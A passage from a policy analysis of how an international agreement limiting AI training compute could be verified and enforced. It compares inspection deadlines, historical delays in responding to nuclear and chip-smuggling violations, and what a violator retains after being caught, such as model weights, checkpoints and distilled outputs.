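| Chemical Weapons Convention: entry to a site with a disputed boundary | 12 hours' notice, then up to 108 hours | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| IAEA: access under the Additional Protocol | usually 24 hours' notice | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
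| IAEA: special inspection | none fixed | no limit |
| Iran deal: access to a disputed site | 24 days | 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues: answer to a request for clarification | 5 days | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues: challenge inspection | 24 hours after the council's decision | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

In even the shortest of these periods, 100,000 chips could perform more than three times the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the danger begins only at 10²⁶ FLOP, confirmation within any of the fixed time limits in the table would finish before the chips reached that level, though the Iran deal's limit would leave very little time for anything else. The earlier example allowed 14 days for confirmation, which is about what the chemical rules would allow if everyone followed them.

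### Evidence that other states will believe

Inspectors and intelligence agencies can be sure of a violation and still fail to convince others. In 1961, Fred Iklé wanted evidence that the public would accept as authoritative and impartial. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) argues that he did not foresee how often other governments would doubt what the United States told them.

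Roberts traces the distrust largely to "yellow rain". In the early 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, where refugees had described a yellow substance falling from the sky. Scientists who studied samples argued that the substance was bee droppings. The administration never won broad support for the charge, and many friendly governments concluded that they couldn't rely on American evidence. Roberts thinks the Clinton administration made matters worse by failing to persuade critics that a pharmaceutical plant it had bombed in Sudan was making weapons, and by not giving other countries convincing proof of its allegations about Iran.

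Better evidence might not have convinced everyone, since a government reluctant to punish the violator can always ask for another test. Roberts also observes that some governments must find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in the punishment.

A broken seal is better evidence than most intelligence because a third country's experts can examine it themselves. But it doesn't reveal what the chip computed. Records that might reveal this contain the owner's secrets, and an intelligence agency that knows may be unwilling to explain how. Baker's earlier study of nuclear treaties found that satellite images and documents shared by national intelligence agencies are also hard to use as proof, because the images can be ambiguous and the documents might be fake. On-site inspections are partly meant to turn such hints into evidence that others will accept.

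Confirmation also depends on who collects the evidence. Scher and colleagues would require both the accuser and the accused to approve the inspectors, and would give the United States and China unfiltered access to everything the coalition's technical body learns. Neither country could then easily claim that the other had invented the data. The number of governments that must be convinced depends on the response. A government that only wants to drop its own limits has to convince only itself, whereas sanctions require convincing every country that is supposed to impose them.

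### How an accused state can play for time

An accused state can first stall by giving inadequate answers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accuser can then ask for another answer and for a group of experts to study the matter, but neither has a deadline. The accuser can take an unresolved concern to a special session of all the members after 60 days, or sooner if it considers the matter urgent. The right to demand an inspection without waiting for these steps is better protection against delay.

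The AI draft is weaker on this point because it requires consensus in the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, so an accused state with a seat there could block one. The chemical treaty's rule, under which an inspection proceeds unless a large majority stops it, would suit AI much better. The draft compensates at declared data centres, where monitoring is continuous and inspectors wouldn't need the council's permission to be present.

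Once inspectors arrive, the accused state can limit what they see. The chemical treaty allows it to cover sensitive equipment and log off computer systems if it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that the equipment and systems have nothing to do with the suspected violation. This protection is sensible at a chemical plant, but at a data centre the inspectors have come to examine the computers. An AI agreement would therefore have to specify in advance which computers stay on and what data the owner must hand over.

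The exits need different rules as well. Chemical inspectors can check goods vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their private cars. Someone could carry a model's weights out on a few storage drives or send them over a network. To stop the drives from leaving, Scher and colleagues would let officials search people as well as vehicles during the 24 hours before access.

A state might also object to particular inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states reject names on the list of proposed inspectors, and Scher and colleagues also propose keeping lists of approved inspectors. Settling the names beforehand prevents most of these disputes from taking up time during the breakout window.

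Delays can occur even when a government acts in good faith, because it often has to get the answer from a company. Under U.S. regulations (*15 C.F.R. § 717.1*), American firms have five working days to respond to an official request about a suspected chemical violation. That fits within the 10 days the chemical treaty allows, but it would use up all five days allowed by the draft AI treaty, or exceed them if a weekend intervened. Shorter treaty deadlines would therefore require changes to domestic law.

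A more patient cheat could deliberately cause so many small faults that the important one looks like another malfunction. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for ambiguous cases to discourage this. The parties could also agree on how many unexplained faults a site may have before inspectors automatically move to the next step.

The accused state can also refuse access. Iran has not let the IAEA into the nuclear facilities that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025 (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Seventeen months after the attack, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The agency has also been unable to inspect an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran's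 ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible for the disruption was blaming the victim (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

Baker and colleagues offer a way to end such a standoff, at least in principle. An agreement can make refusal to cooperate a violation, and the parties can presume that a state that refuses is hiding something, as nuclear inspectors may. Confirmation would then end at the deadline whatever the accused state did. Other governments might still reject the presumption if the state had a plausible reason to keep inspectors out, such as the recent bombing of its facilities.

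## How long have governments taken to act on a known violation?

In the worked example, governments took 30 days to decide on a response and another 7 to carry it out. Both numbers were assumptions, and no AI agreement exists to provide real data. The closest records come from nuclear treaties, where states accused other states of cheating, and from export controls on AI chips, where governments pursued companies and smugglers. In most of these cases, the response took far longer than 37 days.

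### North Korea, 1992 to 2006

North Korea first let IAEA inspectors check its nuclear programme in May 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, a bomb material that forms in reactor fuel, only once. By September, the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. The agency asked for explanations, found them inadequate and requested a special inspection, which North Korea refused. The agency's board declared a breach on 1 April 1993, about seven months after the first sign.

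The board passed the matter to the UN Security Council, which in May 1993 urged North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty. A year of talks followed. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading its reactor, which destroyed evidence of past production and gave it spent fuel containing enough plutonium for several more bombs. The United States drafted sanctions and considered bombing the site. Former president Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang calmed the crisis, and on 21 October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze was in place by November 1994, about 26 months after the first sign. American intelligence agencies thought North Korea already had enough plutonium for one or two bombs, and the freeze did not require North Korea to give it up.

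The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. Within three months the deal collapsed, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council again on 12 February 2003. The council adopted its first sanctions against the nuclear programme on 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a bomb.

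The North Korean case applies to AI in that the facts were fairly clear early on and the delay was mostly political, but an AI violation would progress faster. North Korea needed years to turn its plutonium into a weapon, so a partial solution was still useful after 26 months of diplomacy. In 26 months, the violator with 100,000 chips would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the total in the example.

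### Iran, 2002 to 2006

On 14 August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors first saw the plant in February 2003, and by November the IAEA had reported that Iran had concealed nuclear work for many years. Confirming the facts therefore took about 15 months.

The board formally found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005, 22 months after that report. The United States had wanted to go to the Security Council at once, but Britain, France and Germany preferred to negotiate. The board was still divided in 2005, voting 22 to 1 with 12 abstentions, including Russia and China. It referred the case to the council on 4 February 2006, almost 42 months after the disclosure, and the council imposed its first sanctions on 23 December 2006, after 52 months. By then Iran was running two sets of 164 centrifuges each and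 had enriched uranium to the level used in power stations.

Iran suspended enrichment for much of 2004 and 2005 as a condition of the talks, so the Europeans' delay did produce a real but imperfect pause, and not all 52 months were free time for Iran. An AI agreement could copy this by requiring an accused owner to switch off the suspect chips during consultations, so that the owner would lose something by stalling. But the suspension would achieve little unless it came early, because an owner who has already finished training gives up little by switching off the chips.

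### Iran, 2019 to 2026

The 2015 deal with Iran included an unusual "snapback" provision to avoid a repeat of this delay. If a party to the deal complained to the Security Council of serious non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. A veto of that vote by any permanent member would let the sanctions return, and Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran.

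The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. On 1 July 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limit on its uranium stockpile, which the IAEA confirmed the same day and Iran openly admitted. From 2021 it enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Britain, France and Germany started the snapback, a 30-day automatic process for restoring UN sanctions, on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned on schedule. The three countries had waited more than six years after Iran exceeded the limit, and their right to use the snapback was due to expire that October.

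The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations on 12 June 2025, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The United States joined nine days later. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about. Nuclear facilities were hit again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

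Nobody outside Iran can now say with confidence where the uranium is. The last estimate of the 60% stockpile is 440.9 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. That estimate dates from the day the bombing began, and the IAEA reported on 1 September 2026 that it can't establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). In the quarter before the board's November meeting, inspectors had access only to the undamaged power station at Bushehr (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026).

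Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing stopped them. In November 2026, according to Reuters, the IAEA admitted that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

This case probably resembles an AI violation more than any other nuclear case does, because the attackers could destroy the machines but could not account for what the machines had already made. It also shows a drawback of acting quickly, since a government that strikes a day after the finding gives up whatever inspectors would have learned later.

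### TSMC's chips in Huawei's processors

TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, may not supply the Chinese company Huawei without an American licence. Huawei seems to have got round this by ordering through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TechSpot, citing Reuters, reports that Huawei passed its designs to Sophgo, which then ordered the *dies* (the pieces of silicon that do a processor's computing) from TSMC as if they were its own.

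In 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found TSMC's silicon inside. TSMC stopped shipments to its client Sophgo at about the same time (Taipei Times, 2025). TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* states that the company notified the American and Taiwanese authorities in October. The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025 (Verdict), about three months after the first sign of a violation.

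Penalties took longer. In April 2025, six months after TSMC's notification, the Commerce Department was still investigating, and Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) put the possible fine at more than $1 billion. It also cites an estimate by Lennart Heim, then a RAND researcher, that TSMC made nearly three million dies of this design and that they probably went to Huawei. If only half of them became working processors, each a third as fast as an H100, Huawei gained the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, five times what the violator in the example has. There is no public sign that anyone recovered the dies.

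The US government took about two years to close the gap that made the scheme possible. Until November 2026, TSMC could accept some advanced orders from Chinese designers after checking for itself that a chip fell below the controlled performance level. A rule in force since 19 November narrows the ways of showing that a chip is below that level, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TSMC now has to treat such chips as controlled, and by the next day it had told staff to halt the affected orders, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). One source told the paper that some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect.

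TSMC could respond quickly because it was stopping its own deliveries. Its case is therefore a good guide to how fast a supplier can cut off future chips, but not to how fast anyone can stop the use of chips the violator already has.

### A server-smuggling prosecution

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a front company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the group sent at least $510 million worth of them on to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

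The scheme to divert AI servers to China began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The earliest check that the Justice Department describes is the manufacturer's audit in August 2025, when the auditors were shown replicas because the real servers had already left. The group alledgedly tried to deceive a Commerce Department inspection in the same way. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a grand jury returned an indictment on 17 March 2026, which became public two days later with the first arrests. The indictment came seven months after the audit and about 29 months after the scheme began.

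One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). The third defendant was still a fugitive when the charges became public. The Justice Department did not mention any recovered servers in its announcement.

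If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, the $510 million shipment alone contained almost 13,000 chips. If they ran as fast as H100s, together they could pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days. The criminal case came much too late to affect what these servers computed, though it may still deter other smugglers.

Fines are no quicker. Bosch, the German engineering company, shipped sensor products to Huawei without a licence from September 2020 to September 2024 and agreed to a $36 million penalty in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026). The penalty came 21 months after the last shipment and almost six years after the first.

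Criminal cases are slow partly because prosecutors need proof beyond reasonable doubt and defendants have rights. These are good reasons, but they wouldn't apply between states, because a government can decide to stop observing a treaty without a jury or a conviction. The order of events does carry over. The hardware had moved before anyone looked, and every later step dealt with people instead of chips. An agreement with a register of chips and regular visits should do better, since a registered data centre is hard to move unnoticed.

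### The intervals side by side

| Case | First sign | Formal finding | Decision | Effect | Lag from first sign to effect | What the violator held by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, plutonium | Sept 1992 | 1 Apr 1993 | 21 Oct 1994 | Nov 1994: production freeze | 26 months | Plutonium for perhaps one or two bombs |
| North Korea, enrichment and withdrawal | Oct 2002 | 12 Feb 2003 | 14 Oct 2006 | 14 Oct 2006: UN sanctions | 4 years | A tested bomb |
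| Iran, undeclared enrichment | 14 Aug 2002 | 24 Sept 2005 | 4 Feb 2006: referral | 23 Dec 2006: UN sanctions | 52 months | Two small sets of working centrifuges |
| Iran, limits of the 2015 deal | 1 July 2019 | 1 July 2019 | 28 Aug 2025 | 28 Sept 2025: UN sanctions return | 75 months | Near-weapons-grade uranium, whereabouts unknown |
| TSMC and Huawei | By Oct 2024 | Oct 2024: TSMC's report | About Oct 2024 | About Oct 2024: supply stops | Probably weeks | Up to three million dies |
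| Smuggled servers (alleged) | By Aug 2025 | 17 Mar 2026: indictment | 17 Mar 2026 | 19 Mar 2026: arrests | At least 7 months | At least $510 million worth of servers |

"Effect" marks the date when a measure began, even if the measure achieved little, as in some of these entries. UN sanctions did not stop either country's programme. North Korea has carried out five more nuclear tests since 2006, and its breakout window has never closed.

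Better inspection would have shortened few of these delays. In the snapback case, confirmation was immediate because Iran announced what it was doing. In the other three nuclear cases, 15 to 44 months passed between the formal finding and the effect. Once a government or company had made a decision, carrying it out was usually the shortest stage.

### What makes governments slow

The Security Council can act only if none of its five permanent members vetoes the action, and they often want different things. Roberts says this helped Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The council agreed at first that Iraq must give up its unconventional weapons, and it backed the inspectors for several years. Then some permanent members grew eager to resume the oil trade, and others began to believe that the United States would keep the sanctions until Saddam Hussein fell, whatever the inspectors found. By early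 1998 Iraq had split the council enough to rule out military action.

This problem could be worse for AI. The United States and China, the two states with the most frontier AI, can both veto UN Security Council resolutions, which Iraq, North Korea and Iran could not. Either could therefore block binding UN sanctions for its own violation. Any realistic response would come from outside the council, either under the AI agreement's own rules or from the other country acting alone.

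Competing interests can slow a single government too. In 2024 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed and American agents inspected the company's premises. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side. By 1 December 2026 there were no public charges, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

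Accounts differ on why the case has taken so long. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that the Commerce Department's inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. The department maintains that it followed proper procedure, and the joint statement presents the transfer as the normal next step. Most of the account of a stalled inquiry comes from unnamed officials. Even so, the government that must enforce the rules also wants its chip industry to prosper, and it depends on the seller for evidence about the buyer. The conflict of interest would be sharper under an AI agreement, because a government investigating one of its own leading AI companies might itself benefit from the forbidden model.

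Fear of escalation was decisive in the North Korean case. Pyongyang said in 1994 that it would treat sanctions as an act of war, and Seoul lies within range of its artillery. China had made clear it would not accept sanctions. Roberts writes that most people saw the Agreed Framework as the only alternative to a war that neither China nor Russia would support. Fred Iklé had foreseen a milder form of this reluctance in 1961. He expected the injured side might hesitate to risk other, more promising policies to punish a past violation. That objection gets stronger as time passes, so a violator has good reason to finish quickly.

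Governments are also slow to act when they aren't sure that a violation threatens them. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's cheating, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. With AI, whether a state feels threatened depends on what it thinks the danger is. If a forbidden model could escape everyone's control, every state has a reason to act. If the model mainly gives the violator a military or commercial advantage, states that are friendly to the violator or far from the competition may decide that it doesn't threaten them. Experts disagree about which is true, so a government that wants to stay out can easily find a credible argument for doing so.

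### What makes them faster

The clearest test of penalties agreed in advance comes from American law. A 1994 statute required the president to impose a list of sanctions on any state that exploded a nuclear device, other than the five recognised nuclear powers. India tested on 11 and 13 May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions on 13 May. Pakistan tested on 28 May, and he imposed sanctions on it two days later. In both cases the tests were unmistakable, the law already specified the penalties, and only the president had to sign.

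Other governments gave the United States little or no support for economic penalties against India and Pakistan, as Roberts recounts. Within two months Congress had exempted food exports, partly because American wheat growers stood to lose the Pakistani market, and the president lifted most of the remaining sanctions in 2001. India and Pakistan kept their weapons. An automatic penalty can start a response sooner, but that doesn't make the response effective or lasting.

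The snapback worked as designed once somebody invoked it, although Russia and China refused to recognise the result. But the three European governments had to choose to invoke it, and for six years they judged that threatening to use it was more useful than using it. A trigger that needs a complaint only moves the political decision earlier, where it can take just as long. To remove that decision, the agreement would have to tie the response to something nobody has to declare, such as a count of broken seals above a fixed number or a missed deadline for access.

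Such a trigger will sometimes punish an innocent owner, so it best suits measures that are easy to reverse, such as an order to pause the affected chips. For harsher measures, a deadline for imposing them may help, since the Europeans acted only when waiting longer would have meant losing the option.

A single decision-maker can also act quickly. Syria allows an unusually direct comparison because Israel and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) responded to the same violation. In about March 2007 Israel obtained evidence that Syria was secretly building a reactor suited to making plutonium. It asked the United States to bomb the site, President Bush declined, and Israel destroyed it on 6 September, some six months after the first evidence. The IAEA's board did not find Syria in non-compliance until June 2011, almost four years after the strike, and the Security Council took no action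 on the finding. TSMC and Nvidia also acted within weeks when they only had to stop selling.

But a single decider helps only if it has an interest in responding. Israel did because it felt directly threatened, and TSMC did because it faced a large fine. A single decider with the opposite interest can block a response as effectively as order one. A state acting alone may also be wrong, and nobody is in a position to stop it.

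### Quick corrections leave little trace

These cases are famous largely because they went badly. Historians write books about 14-year crises, but an anomaly resolved by phone within a week may be recorded only in the inspectors' files. The table's average is therefore a poor guide to the average violation.

Some violations have been resolved within months. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute, defected to the United States with evidence of weapons work. American officials demanded that Taiwan shut down the reactor involved, and it did so within about two months. Taiwan relied on the United States for its defence, and both governments kept the matter quiet. In August 2004 South Korea admitted to the IAEA that its scientists had enriched a tiny quantity of uranium without reporting it. The agency's board expressed concern and closed the matter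 in November. Roberts wrote in 2001 that few states had returned to compliance except after a change of regime, but he was looking at public disputes, which are probably harder to resolve.

Other biases make governments look faster than they were. Violations that nobody noticed are missing from the record. The table mostly dates first signs from when they became public, and intelligence agencies may have known earlier, in which case the true lags are longer. The Justice Department's count of seventeen defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations leaves out inquiries that ended without charges, and Megaspeed became widely known only after officials talked to a newspaper.

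The available cases therefore can't be used to estimate how long a response typically takes or how likely one is within 37 days. They do show that governments can know about a serious violation for years without stopping it, even when the facts are undisputed.

The slow cases may be a fair sample of the violations that matter most, so planners should be wary of discounting them as unrepresentative. A state chooses whether to cheat, and it will be more tempted if it has a veto, powerful friends or a credible threat of escalation. Taiwan had none of these against the United States and gave in at once. The states most likely to break an AI agreement on a large scale are the ones that expect a slow response.

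## What does a violator still have after being caught?

After the chips stop, the violator still has the weights and whatever else it generated or learned during the run. It loses only the means to use them on a large scale. Delay therefore matters much more than it would if a late response could undo the violation.

### How large the file is

The file's size is the number of weights, also called parameters, multiplied by the storage each one takes. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second network link moves 1.25 gigabytes per second, so it would transfer the file in about 13 minutes.

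Current models come close to these figures. The French company Mistral released the weights of a trillion-parameter model on 29 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). *Mistral Large 4*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that compresses such models, lists the file at 1,115 gigabytes with 8 bits (one byte) per weight. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters but takes up only 1.56 terabytes because it stores most weights in about 4 bits (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

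| Model and format | File size | Transfer at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters, 8 bits (calculated) | 1,000 GB | 13 minutes |
| Mistral Large 4, 8 bits | 1,115 GB | 15 minutes |
| Mistral Large 4, 4 bits | 605 GB | 8 minutes |
| Mistral Large 4, smallest version | 233 GB | 3 minutes |
| Kimi K3, about 4 bits | 1,561 GB | 21 minutes |

The smaller versions of Mistral Large 4 round each weight more coarsely. Unsloth measured how often compressed versions agreed with the original on the most likely next token (a word or part of one). The 4-bit version agreed 97.8% of the time, and the smallest version, which fits in the memory of a 256-gigabyte desktop computer, agreed 90.6% of the time. A different token isn't always worse, but small differences can add up over a long task.

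Ansari's point that a large file makes unauthorised copying easier to notice applies mainly when the copying has to be done quickly. In the earlier example, 51 days pass between the first sign of tampering and an effective response. Copying the 8-bit file over that time would take about 2 megabits per second, less than a high-definition video stream. The violator also owns the building, so it may not need to hide the transfer.

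If a government destroyed 99 of 100 copies of an AI model file, the violator would still have the same model, whereas a state that hands over half its enriched uranium has only half as much left.

### Training resumes where it stopped

A checkpoint lets a violator carry its progress from one violation to the next. Suppose governments always stop a violator that has 100,000 chips within five days. Each attempt then adds about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A dangerous model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP would take 29 days to train, so each response seems to come well in time. But if the violator gets its chips back each time and resumes from the last checkpoint, it will finish the model during the sixth attempt.

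A response that only interrupts the training run leaves the violator free to continue it later, so the breakout time shrinks with every attempt. It is 29 days at first but only about four after five attempts, when a five-day response is too late. Governments therefore need to know how far the violator has already got, so that they can compare the breakout window with the training that remains.

A violator can also divide a training run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that clusters of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. The violator's 100,000 chips would make up twenty such clusters. Shutting one down would slow the run by a twentieth but erase none of its progress, provided that another cluster had the latest checkpoint.

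Inspectors can use the same property. Baker and colleagues describe a check on declared training in which a verifier picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them.

A checkpoint that lets a training run resume exactly where it stopped is larger than the finished model, because it also stores running averages used to adjust the weights. At a plausible 12 bytes per parameter, the checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model would be 12 terabytes and could be copied over the same link in under three hours. A violator that saved only the weights could still continue the run, after some extra training to rebuild the averages. Developers who adapt downloaded models routinely start from the weights alone.

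An old checkpoint loses some value as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold reduction each year in the operations needed for training. At that rate, a violator could reproduce last year's work with a third of the original compute, and short violations spaced years apart would add up to much less than a single long run. But their draft treaty would restrict research on better methods, and the more successful those restrictions were, the longer an old checkpoint would keep its value.

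### What an unfinished model is worth

The value of an interrupted run depends on what the violator could have had without cheating. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips (Franzen 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). If each of those chips is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the violator in the example could do the same amount of computing in six days. It would gain little, because anyone can download Mistral Large 4. The violator gains mainly from training that takes its model past the best one available to everybody.

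Some of the most valuable training comes late. Mistral released a public preview of a model in early October 2026, then gave it three more weeks of *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Mistral reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of tasks done by typing commands into a computer, rose from 28% to 41%, with "no signs of saturation". It also needed 30% fewer output tokens on the test.

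Stopping Mistral before those three weeks would have cut its final score by almost a third, but the unfinished model had already passed Kimi K3's score of 21%. A violator stopped near the end of a run would likewise miss a real improvement but keep a very capable model.

The late stage can also need little computing, which makes it hard to prevent. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had turned DeepSeek-V3 into a model that reasons at length before answering. Reinforcement learning alone raised the model's score on a mathematics competition for American school students from about 16% to more than 70%. This took about 500 chips and a little over a week, less than a twentieth of the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3. Developers have since put much more computing into this stage, so a 2026 model would probably need more. But a violator that kept its weights and a small hidden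 cluster might still finish training after losing its main data centre.

Stopping a run early does the most damage during the initial training on text. Developers usually reduce the size of the adjustments to the weights near the end of that phase, often over the last tenth or so, and the model improves noticeably as they do. A checkpoint from before this step performs worse than the amount of computing used to train it would suggest. But a violator that expects to be stopped could take this step earlier, and a long response lag would give it plenty of time.

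Over a whole programme of research, the late gains could be much larger. Gan models an illustrative scenario in which AI speeds up its own development, starting when it automates the engineering of AI systems and ending when it surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months at full speed, but the second half of the progress happens in about the last three. A response after 15 months would leave the violator halfway, while a response at 18 months would be too late to prevent any of the progress. Nobody has observed such an acceleration from start to finish.

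### Outputs, methods and people

A developer can transfer part of a model's ability to a weaker model by training the weaker one to imitate the stronger one's answers, a technique called *distillation*. DeepSeek did this in 2025 with about 800,000 examples, mostly produced by its reasoning model. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on these examples scored about 73% on a mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47%.

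A violator that deleted its forbidden model but kept 800,000 answers the model had written could use them to train a smaller model that was nearly as good at some tasks. An order to delete the weights would therefore also have to cover the outputs and every model trained on them. The answers take up far less space than the weights and look like ordinary text. This kind of training, called distillation, has limits because the smaller model learns best what the examples show and may lack the breadth of the original.

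A violator also keeps what it learned about training. According to *Kimi K3*, the model's page on the hosting site Hugging Face, design changes made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as in its predecessor, Kimi K2. If a violator made a comparable discovery during an illicit run, a later run that would have taken 29 days would take less than 12. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2. An improvement of that size would shorten the 29-day run to about four days.

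Discoveries like the transformer are rare, so a single illicit run would probably teach the violator something more modest. Many of the lessons would be negative, such as which settings make a large run fail. Negative findings also reduce the computing needed for later runs, and they fit in a short document or in somebody's memory.

Scher and colleagues believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. They think this helps enforcement, because governments would know whom to interview. This scarcity also makes an experienced team valuable. A team that has completed an illicit training run has working software for a very large cluster and knows how to recover from the faults that interrupt training.

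In nuclear programmes too, an engineer who knows how to enrich uranium remains a concern after an attack on the plant. But the engineer needs a new plant to make anything, whereas a violator who has the model's weights already has the product.

### Why nobody can prove that every copy is gone

A violator could offer to delete the model in front of inspectors. The inspectors could first check the file's hash to confirm that it was the right one, and there may be ways to show that a particular memory device has been erased. But the inspectors still wouldn't know whether another copy existed, because copying a file doesn't change it or record in it how many copies were made.

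When South Africa gave up its six nuclear bombs, the IAEA could compare the remaining uranium with the records of the plant that had made it. A large shortfall would have suggested hidden material. AI inspectors can't check for hidden copies of a model this way, because one training run can yield any number of copies.

Searching for hidden copies has limited value. Suppose inspectors think there is a 90% chance that a violator has kept a secret copy, and a search would find such a copy half the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 82%. Further searches would help if each had an independent chance of success, but a copy hidden well enough to escape one search will escape others of the same kind. The violator can also encrypt the copy, which makes it look like random data, and split it among several drives.

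Network records could help only if someone reliable had kept them throughout. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring it closely. This is a sensible precaution for a lawful model, but it comes too late after a violation, because the violator controlled the building during training and may have sent copies anywhere.

A defector with a drive, or an intercepted message containing the model's outputs, could prove that a copy survives, but a violator that has deleted every copy has no way to prove it. The violator therefore has less reason to delete anything, because other governments would keep suspecting it either way.

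### How many copies a given number of chips can run

The weights can't be run without chips. To answer a question at a useful speed, a system normally has to hold all the weights in its chips' memory, along with the text it is working on. Nvidia's B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory, according to Spheron, a cloud computing company. Eight B200s have 1,536 gigabytes, enough to hold Mistral Large 4, which takes up 1,115 gigabytes, with about 420 to spare. At eight chips per copy, 100,000 chips could hold 12,500 copies and 1,000 chips could hold 125.

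Actual installations fall on both sides of this estimate. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a guide to running an earlier trillion-parameter model, lists 16 H200 chips, which have less memory than B200s, as a tested setup for running the 8-bit version on long texts. Nvidia has tested a later version, Kimi K2.6, on four B200s at 4 bits per weight. This agrees with the memory requirement of about 640 gigabytes given in Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*. Hyperstack, another cloud company, notes that the larger Kimi K3 can run on 16 B200s.

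| Model and format | Chips for one copy | Copies on 100,000 chips | Copies on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters, 8 bits (calculated) | 8 B200 | 12,500 | 125 |
| Kimi K2, 8 bits, long texts | 16 H200 | 6,250 | 62 |
| Kimi K2.6, 4 bits | 4 B200 | 25,000 | 250 |
| Kimi K3, about 4 bits | 16 B200 | 6,250 | 62 |

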